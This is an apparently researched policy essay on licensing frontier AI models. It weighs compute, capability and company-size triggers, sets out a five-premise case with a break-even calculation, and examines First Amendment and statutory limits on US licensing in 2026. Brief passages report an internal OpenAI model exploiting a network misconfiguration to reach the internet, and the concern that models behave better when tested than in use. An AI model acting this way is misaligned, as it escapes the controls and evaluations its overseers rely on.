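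The deeper objection to compute thresholds is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that performs better when given more computing time to answer a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. More recently, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had trained a model that outperformed a published model from *Science* that was a hundred times larger. A compute threshold can still serve as a first filter, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, but falling below it does not show that a model is safe.

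### Capability evaluation

A capability test measures the danger directly, so it is the only one of the three triggers that could identify the small chemistry model. It still works when training gets cheaper, although there are more models to test. But a regulator would first have to know that the chemistry model existed, and a small firm below every other threshold would have no duty to report it.

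Test scores also depend on details that would be hard to specify in a statute. When Anthropic recently updated the software for a virology test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, but a legal threshold of 0.57 would have covered only Opus 5 before the update and only Mythos 5 after it. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, which set a fixed score of 80%, would have had the same problem.

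A tester can also miss an ability by not trying hard enough. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview kept improving as it spent more computation on an attack, up to the limit of the test. A regulator with a smaller computing budget might have passed the model. Tests can also fail when models do so well that the score no longer distinguishes between them. On a test of running influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored within the range Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

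Even an accurate test result applies only to the version tested, so a fine-tuned or distilled model needs its own test. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look, and for now the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. A law could reduce this problem by making the tests mandatory, but it would then need another criterion for deciding which developers must run them.

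### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base that trigger on the company. Their sample text applies the $1 billion threshold to spending in the previous year or planned spending in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, which American law often regulates by size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, while a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

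This approach covers risks that don't come from any single model. A company might lose a valuable training technique to a spy, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also create a danger by letting a highly capable agent that knows little about biological weapons work with a weaker model that knows a lot about them. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide how much fine-tuning makes a new model, since the company would report on all of its models at regular intervals and whenever it made a decision likely to increase their abilities substantially.

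A company could try to avoid coverage by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that the trigger covers too few developers. The trigger misses every small firm in the table above. As training gets cheaper, a firm spending much less than $1 billion may be able to build something dangerous. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict controls on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so Ball and Ramakrishnan put more emphasis on strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They still think the largest developers need special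 rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear among them first.

The proposal doesn't specify what those rules should be, and they could range from public disclosure to supervision like that of a nuclear plant. A licensing law can use a company's size to determine who must apply, but it must also define the act that requires permission, which the proposal leaves open. If that act is training or releasing a sufficiently powerful model, regulators still need a way to measure models. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for triggers that combine company and model criteria, such as a company's spending and whether it has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

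### What nobody can know before training

A model can gain abilities that its developer did not specifically train for. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's findings, the model's skill at attacking software came from general improvements in reasoning and understanding code, and Anthropic had not trained for it specifically. The company gives a similar account of Claude Sonnet 5, which it also did not optimise for cyber work. An official reading such a model's training plan would therefore have found no attack skills listed.

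Related abilities do not always improve together, which limits what anyone can infer from earlier models. In one of Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were almost equally good at finding flaws, and each made some progress in about 79% of trials. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so on four. Someone forecasting from the models' skill at finding flaws would have missed this difference, which matters most to a victim.

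Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that some may remain unclear until training ends or even later. A model's capabilities also depend on the tools a deployer connects to it and how much computation a user spends on a question, neither of which is settled when the developer applies for permission to train.

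Before training, officials can check how much computation is planned, how secure the site is and who the company is. They can only guess whether the model will help a novice make a poison or break into a hospital's network. Refusing permission whenever they are unsure would block many harmless models, but they would almost never refuse if they required proof of danger. A licence to train is therefore easier to justify when it is based on what officials can check.

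## The argument for requiring a licence, premise by premise

Checking that a training site is secure is a modest power. Refusing permission for a model that a company has already paid to build is a much larger one. The argument for giving a regulator that power needs five premises:

1. Some AI models could enable severe harm.
2. Once someone has stolen or published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
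3. Developers do not bear the full cost of the harm.
4. A regulator can tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones well enough.
5. Refusing or delaying some models costs less than it saves.

If premise 2 were false, a regulator could let companies release their models and withdraw the dangerous ones later. If premise 3 were false, developers would have their own reasons to hold dangerous models back. Most critics of licensing concentrate on premises 4 and 5, which concern the regulator.

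### Premise 1: some models could enable severe harm

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, question how much AI models add to existing dangers. They compare the concern to the alarm in 2010, when a company announced a life form with a computer-designed genome. Congress held a hearing, and commentators feared that amateurs would build viruses at home, but the disasters did not happen. Similar fears arose about chatbots in 2023. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour using several chatbots and obtained the names of four candidate pandemic pathogens and advice on making them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar guidance on Wikipedia. They suggest that governments might achieve more by controlling laboratories and raw materials.

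This objection concerns the information that chatbots could provide in 2023. It has little force when applied to computer attacks, because a model can carry them out itself and there are no raw materials to control. Mythos Preview captured a simulated company network, which is better evidence for the premise than any list of pathogens. Even in biology, AI may weaken the controls that Guha and colleagues prefer. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, opposes approval before release, but warns that AI could help design dangerous genetic sequences that DNA suppliers would not detect with their screening databases.

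Anderljung and colleagues note that automated searches for software flaws could benefit defenders more than attackers, as long as defenders can fix the flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. For cyber capabilities, it therefore makes more sense to grant a licence on the condition that defenders get access first than to refuse one outright.

### Premise 2: nobody can recall a model's weights

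Weights are computer files, so this premise is hard to deny. Howard (2023), an AI researcher who favours open-source models, accepts it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* but draws the opposite conclusion. Howard expects people who want power to get the full models through bribery, blackmail or theft, or to spend about $100 million training their own. Everyone else would have only a restricted service such as a chatbot. The few groups with full access could become more powerful than any state. Howard would instead regulate how people use AI, especially in high-risk systems such as those used in medicine, and protect sensitive sites such as chemical laboratories.

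Rules on use work well against hospitals and banks, which are easy to find and have something to lose. They do much less to stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home. Howard replies that if AI can find a weak point for attackers, it can also find it for defenders. That is reasonable, but Howard admits that repairs could be a big job. Until they are finished, it matters whether attackers already have the weights.

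*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that a drug that fails its trials usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but thieves could still use a model that never reached the market. Even leading developers have trouble containing their systems. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and the company paused some training. Lorica is cautious about new regulation in general but considers security requirements for training the least controversial of the current proposals.

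Howard also warns that the effects of regulation may be impossible to undo, and this objection is harder to answer. Even if Congress repealed a licensing law, it could not easily bring back the competitors that the law had kept out.

### Premise 3: developers do not bear the full cost

A developer collects the revenue from a model, while much of the harm falls on strangers, such as the patients of a hacked hospital. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Damages could make the developer pay for some of the harm, but a catastrophe might cost more than any company can pay.

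Developers do have something to lose, because customers and investors may desert a company whose model does serious damage. Some have also shown restraint that no law required. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and Lorica notes that the company has given researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. But a company can abandon voluntary restraint when it becomes too expensive, and its restraint does not bind competitors.

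Developers also do not collect the full benefit of their models. Koonin lists better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and improved weather forecasts, all of which help people far outside the industry. A developer might therefore be too slow to release a useful model as well as too quick to release a dangerous one. When a licence is wrongly refused, society loses more than the company loses in revenue, though this does not make the developer's judgment about dangerous models any more reliable.

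### Premise 4: a regulator can tell which models are acceptable

Carpenter and Ezell define "approval regulation" as mandatory tests whose results the regulator uses to decide whether a company may proceed. It works for drugs because officials can identify the molecule and its maker, can see that trials are taking place, and know roughly what might go wrong. Some of the dangers of AI may be ones nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not allow for a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that a model might behave better during a test than in use.

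Guha and colleagues observe that a good safety test imitates real use, as a crash test imitates a common kind of crash, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for a test to imitate. Frequent updates are another difficulty. The FDA, which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, has begun to explore plans that let manufacturers make limited changes under the original approval. Those limits are much easier to set for a device with one purpose than for a general-purpose model.

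Schuett and colleagues offer a partial answer. They think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Regulators would therefore start with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, supervise companies closely, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. This could avoid a problem described in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a piece of fiction in which a safety researcher has spent two months on a question that seems far more important than the official safety tests, which everyone knows are out of date. The researcher's manager says the safety team's job is to get the model through the tests.

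But broad principles need skilled officials to apply them, and Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that regulators have limited expertise and information. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing comparable. Private testers could fill some of the gap. Lorica worries that they would resemble the credit rating agencies, which took money from banks before the financial crisis and gave top grades to many of their risky mortgage securities. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested products against independent standards.

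Regulators can also improve with practice. America's first general drug law, in 1906, let the government inspect and remove drugs already on the market but not refuse new ones. The power to veto new drugs came later, as pharmacology and statistics advanced. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a veto improves the evidence, because companies test more when the regulator's standard is higher than their own, and behave better when they will need approval for future products.

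The FDA's record shows the limits of this process. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do follow-up research. They also acknowledge that the worst AI disasters might leave no chance to learn from them. Premise 4 is thus most plausible for known dangers that a tester can simulate, such as breaking into a computer network, and least plausible for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

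### Premise 5: refusal and delay cost less than they save

A regulator does not need to be right every time, and may not even need to be right most of the time. Suppose that developers submit 100 models for approval and that two are dangerous. The regulator's test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. (These figures are hypothetical, since nobody knows the real ones.) On average, the regulator refuses:

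- 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 dangerous models;
- 98 × 0.1 = 9.8 safe models.

So 9.8 of the 11.6 refusals, or 84%, are mistakes, even though the test is fairly accurate, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones 49 to 1. Refusal can still be worthwhile if a dangerous release does enough damage. Let D be the average harm from releasing a dangerous model and W the average loss from wrongly refusing a safe one. The licence prevents 1.8D of harm and causes 9.8W of losses, so it is worthwhile if D is more than 9.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 5.4, times W.

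This threshold is higher than it may sound, because D is an average across dangerous models, many of which may never contribute to a disaster. If a wrongful refusal costs $500 million, D has to exceed about $2.7 billion. If only one dangerous release in a hundred leads to a catastrophe and the rest do no harm, that catastrophe has to cost more than about $270 billion.

The break-even figure changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row of the table below changes one of them.

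| Assumption | Dangerous models refused | Safe models refused | D must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.8 | 9.8 | 5.4 × W |
| 10 models in 100 are dangerous | 9 | 9 | 1 × W |
| 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous | 0.09 | 9.99 | 111 × W |
| Test catches only half of dangerous models | 1 | 9.8 | 9.8 × W |
| Test wrongly fails only 1% of safe models | 1.8 | 0.98 | 0.5 × W |
| Half of the harm happens anyway, through other models | 1.8 | 9.8 | 10.9 × W |

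The share of dangerous models makes the largest difference, which is a good reason to require licences only for the most capable models. Testing every refused model again would also lower the figure. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the final refusals are 1.6 dangerous models and one safe one, and D only has to exceed 0.6 × W, but the number of dangerous models released rises from 0.2 to almost 0.4. The errors would probably not be independent, though, since a harmless model that fails one test because of its extensive chemistry knowledge is likely to fail the next.

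A licence requirement can work even if a high share of refusals are mistaken. If it leads developers to repair or abandon dangerous models before applying, officials will see fewer of those models, and a larger share of refusals will be mistakes.

The calculation so far leaves out the loss from delaying all 100 models. If each delay causes 5% of the loss from a wrongful refusal, the break-even figure rises from 5.4 to 8.2. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time for drugs fell from 2.8 years in 1986–1992 to about ten months for standard applications in 2018, perhaps because the agency accepted less evidence. Even ten months could be most of the time between generations of AI models. Lorica considers short delays for safety testing reasonable. In favour of licensing, a refusal is often temporary, and a developer that can repair the model and reapply, or offer it to fewer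 users, loses much less than the model's full value.

### Entry barriers and regulatory capture

A licence may also raise W by reducing competition, an effect that lasts longer than any single refusal. Guha and colleagues point to the drug industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion. Regulation doesn't account for all of that, since companies would run some trials anyway. But Carpenter and Ezell agree that the main expense of approval is the required experiments, not the agency's decision. Large firms bear such costs more easily than small ones, as Marcus and Altman warned in 2023.

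The usual remedy is to exempt small firms, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested spending threshold would do. This protects most start-ups, but a firm trying to catch up with the leaders would face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that approval regulation works best in the kind of concentrated industry that critics fear, because officials can keep track of a few large companies.

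Hawley worried in 2023 that industries end up controlling their regulators, a problem known as regulatory capture. Howard fears that a licensing board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology would attract people who want that power for themselves. Supporters of regulation worry about industry influence too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

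A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers leaked in October 2026 and gave some support to this worry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates responded angrily, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Howard predicted that large companies would use strict rules to shut out competitors, but if Hashim is right, Anthropic wanted weaker rules for itself. A captured regulator could approve the leading companies' models too easily, examine newcomers' models too harshly, or do both.

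### Open-weight models and research

Howard's later essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), points out that large companies mostly offer their models through products or APIs without releasing the weights. A law that controls only the release of weights would therefore barely affect these companies, and might help them by restraining their open-weight competitors. Premise 2 justifies some unequal treatment, but a strict licence could amount to a ban on open developers' strongest models.

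Research would suffer as well. Guha and colleagues note that openness has helped people find and fix flaws in computer security. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024) credits open-source work with most of the recent progress in AI safety. It also argues that regulation should favour newcomers over established companies. A licensing rule could exempt weaker open models, which would preserve much of this research, but the dangers of the strongest models need study most.

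Not all established companies want to restrict open weights. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed within days of its publication (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign, though it said it also opposed a ban.

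### Development abroad

Koonin's main objection is that a national regulator cannot control a global technology. Banks put up with supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found the rules intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its weights. Inspectors also could not easily find unlicensed training, because to outsiders, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks like running a weather forecast. Koonin argues that if only Western countries slowed down, they would hand the lead to less accountable governments.

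The example of hidden training is less persuasive for frontier models. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the lower threshold in the licensing proposals. Carpenter and Ezell note that frontier training uses so much computing power that the companies supplying that power may be able to detect the training. A developer that moved abroad might still need a licence, because a country can require one for any model sold to its residents, wherever the developer trained it. Countries also don't always compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation, for example, used to be looser than American regulation and moved towards the American standard.

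None of this helps much against a foreign open-weight model that anyone can download. If such a model matches a refused model six months later, the refusal has delayed access to those capabilities by six months. That may be long enough to repair the most serious software flaws, but it is much less useful than preventing the harm altogether, and it would raise the break-even figure in the screening example well above 5.4.

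Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, share the concern about driving developers abroad. They want the government to avoid heavy regulation for now but build its ability to regulate later. This is attractive if evidence of danger arrives gradually, but riskier if it arrives suddenly, because licensing takes time to set up. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of work by Guha and colleagues, estimates that it would take months or years. Preparation would have to include hiring the staff and developing the tests that a licence would need.

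### Political abuse of approval

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, argues that officials would probably use approval to punish companies the government dislikes, and that the risk is especially high for AI because people use it to create speech. It made this argument soon after the export controls of June 2026, but concluded that this informal control was in some ways worse than a formal licence, because a licensing law passed by Congress would at least require officials to publish their reasons and allow an appeal.

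That concession weakens the objection, because a government without a licensing law may still find ways to block models. It also exposes a conflict within the case for licensing. The broad principles that Schuett and colleagues recommend are easier to adapt to new dangers than detailed rules, but they also make it easier for a hostile official to invent a reason for refusal. Published reasons and an independent appeal would make this harder and would also correct honest mistakes, though they would add some delay. If appeals reversed half of the wrongful refusals in the screening example without letting any dangerous models through, D would have to exceed only 2.7 times W.

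## Whether a government may lawfully require a licence

An independent appeal is a good idea, and in the United States the Constitution may also require one. The First Amendment bars the federal government and the states from abridging the freedom of speech, so whether a licence is lawful depends largely on what it restricts. If releasing a model is ordinary trade, like selling a drug, courts will accept almost any reasonable licensing rule, but if it is speech, the government has to pass a harder test. A law that singles out speech for its content faces "strict scrutiny" and must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that affects speech for reasons unrelated to its content faces "intermediate scrutiny" and must be substantially related to an important interest. Intermediate scrutiny also covers rules on conduct that carries a message, such as burning a draft card, as long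 as the government's reason for the rule is unrelated to the message.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a language model's output is speech, as Mark and Scher note in *Governing AI R&D* (2025).

### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids a communication in advance, instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

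The doctrine against prior restraint is the strongest objection to a licence to publish, because applicants cannot publish until an official approves. The licence delays even harmless speech, which a law punishing harmful speech would leave alone.

Courts occasionally let the government block publication. In 1979 a federal court blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, which left nothing to protect. Published model weights would create the same problem, so a licence is useful because it applies before publication, which also makes it constitutionally suspect.

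Mark and Scher distinguish outright bans on publication from licensing systems, which courts tolerate if they include procedural safeguards. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a state board had to approve every film before a cinema could show it. The Supreme Court held that a film censor must, within a short fixed period, either grant the licence or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. That court must also rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence arbitrarily.

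These safeguards fit AI licensing badly. *Certified Safe* would make the developer prove that a model meets every requirement, while *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government. Under a licensing scheme, an activity also normally stays unlawful if the government never replies, which *Freedman* does not allow. With the full safeguards, licensing would be closer to a government power to block an activity by a deadline. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill sets a 60-day deadline, but it also has officials score applicants partly on reputation, and courts distrust that kind of discretion.

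Courts might accept fewer procedural safeguards for AI licences. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), about licences for sexually oriented businesses, the lead opinion required a prompt decision and access to a court but did not make the city bear the burden of proof there. One reason was that a business has a strong incentive to challenge a refusal. An AI company that has spent heavily on training has an even stronger one. In 2002 the Court relaxed the requirements further for permits to hold events in a Chicago park, requiring only adequate standards and effective court review because the permit rules did not depend on the content of the events.

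### Computer code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. Export rules required a licence to share it, and the State Department refused permission for both the program and a paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. An appeals court held in 1999 that the First Amendment protected Snuffle's source code, the version that people write and read, because cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended without a new ruling. The 1999 opinion is therefore not binding precedent, although other courts often cite it.

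In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that encryption source code was protected speech, but added that what the code can do matters when judges weigh the government's interest. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court treated a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs as speech. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the law was aimed at what the program did to DVDs and not at the information it conveyed to programmers.

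The slogan "code is speech" is too broad, as Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). In an example he borrows from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. Mark and Scher list later cases in which courts upheld controls based on what software does, including a registration rule for sellers of trading programs and restrictions on files for 3D-printed guns.

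### A licence to train

A licence to train is the easiest to defend, at least if it concerns hardware and security. Mark and Scher think hardware falls outside the First Amendment, and a rule that training sites must be secured against theft applies regardless of what text the developer uses.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the best legal case against licensing. Developers select a language model's training text, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects social media companies' editorial judgment when they select and arrange other people's posts. Paradis argues that choosing training data involves the same kind of judgment. If so, laws on the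 size, development or release of language models would face strict scrutiny, as a law on the resolution of photographs would.

Other writers apply similar reasoning to a model's values. In a court brief supporting Anthropic, the free-speech organisation FIRE and four other groups (2026) argue that the safeguards Anthropic builds into its model Claude are expressive choices. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, compares Anthropic's training of Claude on a written "constitution" to the work of a website designer. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that Colorado could not compel that designer to create wedding sites against her beliefs.

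These arguments show that some training choices are expressive, but many licensing conditions would not restrict those choices. A developer required to secure its site can still train on any text and give the model any values. A compute threshold is harder to classify because it limits the size of a model, though it doesn't favour one opinion over another. The government's legal position would be weakest if officials reviewed the training data itself, because they could then refuse a licence over the views in it. *Certified Safe* proposes that applicants describe their training data, so a law based on it would have to limit how officials could use those descriptions.

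### A licence to publish weights

Rozenshtein agrees with Mark and Scher that weights are probably not speech. A programmer can read the few lines of source code that define a small model, but even an expert can't read ideas in the billions of numbers that training produces. Weights are more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Mark and Scher say that the *Bernstein* appeals court denied protection to object code. Rozenshtein reports more precisely that it declined to rule on the question, so the case supports the government's position less than Mark and Scher suggest.

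Paradis replies that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, and that the First Amendment protects music even when it states no idea. That is a good answer to the claim that unreadable data can never be speech. But a disc plays back a particular recording, while a model's weights can produce a poem or a working exploit, depending on the request. Even if weights are speech, *Corley* suggests that the government could restrict them for what they do. Whether refusing a licence was lawful would then depend largely on whether officials refused it because the model could break into a computer network or because they disliked its answers.

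Rozenshtein allows an exception when a restriction prevents people from using a model at all. The government likewise could not ban a video game just because its object code is not speech. He expects the exception to matter little, since most people use models through the cloud. It would matter more if a developer had no cloud service or if officials refused to allow the model in any form.

### A licence to offer access

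Regulators have the best evidence about a model just before customers get access, but the free-speech claim is also strongest at that point, because customers receive mostly words. Americans have a right to receive speech even from people who have no right to speak to them. The Supreme Court relied on this right in 1965 to protect people who wanted communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that this right covers AI output too, and Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect output when a person uses a model as a tool. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, expects much weaker protection, because a chatbot responds to individual users and does not serve as a public square.

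Courts have barely begun to address this question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a chatbot, a federal judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech but declined "at this stage" to hold that the output was protected, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. In August 2026 another federal judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, partly by ordering federal agencies to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) bases the free-speech ruling on the company's criticism of the government, so it does not resolve FIRE's argument about Claude's design. The same reasoning would prevent officials from punishing a critic by refusing a licence, even under a valid licensing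 law.

### Whether approval could survive

Mark and Scher argue that a requirement for approval before release could survive a constitutional challenge even if courts protect model output as speech. Their first reason is that safety tests check for dangerous conduct, such as scheming or help with weapons, not opinions. They contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. If courts accept the distinction, they would apply only intermediate scrutiny to the law.

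Mark and Scher admit that courts may reject this argument, because instructions for making a weapon are still text and a requirement to remove them could unintentionally change a model's other answers. They therefore also argue that a licence could pass strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful help, such as legal training, without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

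FIRE also cites *Holder*, since the Court refused to relax its scrutiny merely because the law concerned national security. Both readings are fair. But the ban in *Holder* applied to help coordinated with particular foreign groups and did not cover independent advocacy. A licensing requirement would stop an unlicensed developer from offering a model to anyone, so the precedent is weaker support than Mark and Scher suppose.

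Paradis's position leaves some room for regulation. He notes that national security laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny, and that courts have let governments punish people for spreading instructions on making illegal drugs. Refusing a licence would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge if tests had shown a specific, severe danger and no lesser restriction, such as limiting access to vetted users, would contain it. On present evidence, that would be easier to show for cyber intrusion than for chemistry. The publisher of Mark and Scher's paper, which now lists it as Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), describes the analysis as a starting point.

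### A model that persuades too well

When a model helps someone make a poison, the harm comes from what that person does next, whereas the supposed harm of a model persuading someone is that the listener now believes something. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about drug marketing, the Supreme Court held that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. That holding comes close to ruling out refusing a licence because a model is too persuasive.

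A state might reply that it is restricting a tool rather than a message, and that its test measures how far opinion moves in either direction. But the test would still measure the effect of words on listeners, and officials would have to choose its topics. The technology's novelty is unlikely to help the state either. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, points to the Supreme Court's 2011 decision on violent video games as a barrier to giving new media weaker protection.

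Under strict scrutiny, preventing fraud might count as a compelling interest, but preventing people from changing their minds would not. As Mark and Scher note, the First Amendment protects propaganda, and the Supreme Court has refused to exclude false statements as a class from its protection. A persuasion licence would also be far too broad, since every leading model would need one. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that if AI output had no protection, the government would have almost limitless power over what information AI may provide. That warning applies especially to a persuasion licence, because officials could decide which models were allowed to influence what the public thinks of those officials.

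A rule against secretly instructing a chatbot to change users' views would be narrower and more likely to survive a legal challenge, but even rules that only require disclosure can raise First Amendment problems. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case.

Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. The case may show how far a state can restrict a tool for what it produces. Masnick called the law badly overbroad in a July 2026 Techdirt post. A federal appeals court is reviewing the law, according to Kosseff's *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026). Even if Minnesota wins, the decision may not support restrictions on AI persuasion, because a persuasive argument, unlike a fake nude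 image, usually doesn't injure an identifiable person.

### Authority from Congress

A licence that satisfies the First Amendment must still be authorised by statute. Under the "major questions doctrine", courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let it push the country from coal to other sources of electricity. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An agency that relied on a few general words in an old law to license AI would probably lose on both grounds.

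The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president prioritise defence orders and collect information from industry. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report on powerful models. Bullock and colleagues considered the public arguments against that use legally dubious. Mark and Scher are more doubtful about using the Act, because it exists to increase the supply of critical goods, whereas a licence restricts supply. They also point out that requiring developers to report a training run does not give the government power to stop a model's release. The two papers agree on licensing itself. Bullock and colleagues surveyed existing laws, from emergency powers to consumer protection, and concluded that they could not support a full licensing system.

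The FDA can regulate AI in medical devices and the FAA can regulate it in aircraft, but neither can license a general-purpose model. After the government used an export-control statute against two Anthropic models in June 2026, Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called on Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process.

Congress would not have to write every test into the statute, but Mark and Scher think it should make clear that the agency may restrict both the release of a model's weights and access to the model through an API. The agency would have to justify its criteria, because courts overturn rules that are "arbitrary and capricious". A fixed pass mark would be hard to defend if, as with Anthropic's virology test, a software update could change which models scored above it.

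Writing the rules could also take too long. White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment on a complex rule 180 days, and a second review another 90. These steps alone can take 360 days, and developers may have released a new generation of models by then. Congress can shorten or waive these steps, but it would still have to give developers a fair procedure. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify when a developer gains a legal entitlement to a model, because from then on the government would owe the developer due process before taking it away.

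## Licensing without a statute: the United States in 2026

Congress had written no such procedure by June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Within a month, the Trump administration had also approved the first customers for OpenAI's next model and cleared the model for public release. Yet President Trump had just signed an executive order describing the government's review of new models as voluntary.

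### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public could wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, Trump pulled an earlier version amid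 concerns about American competitiveness.

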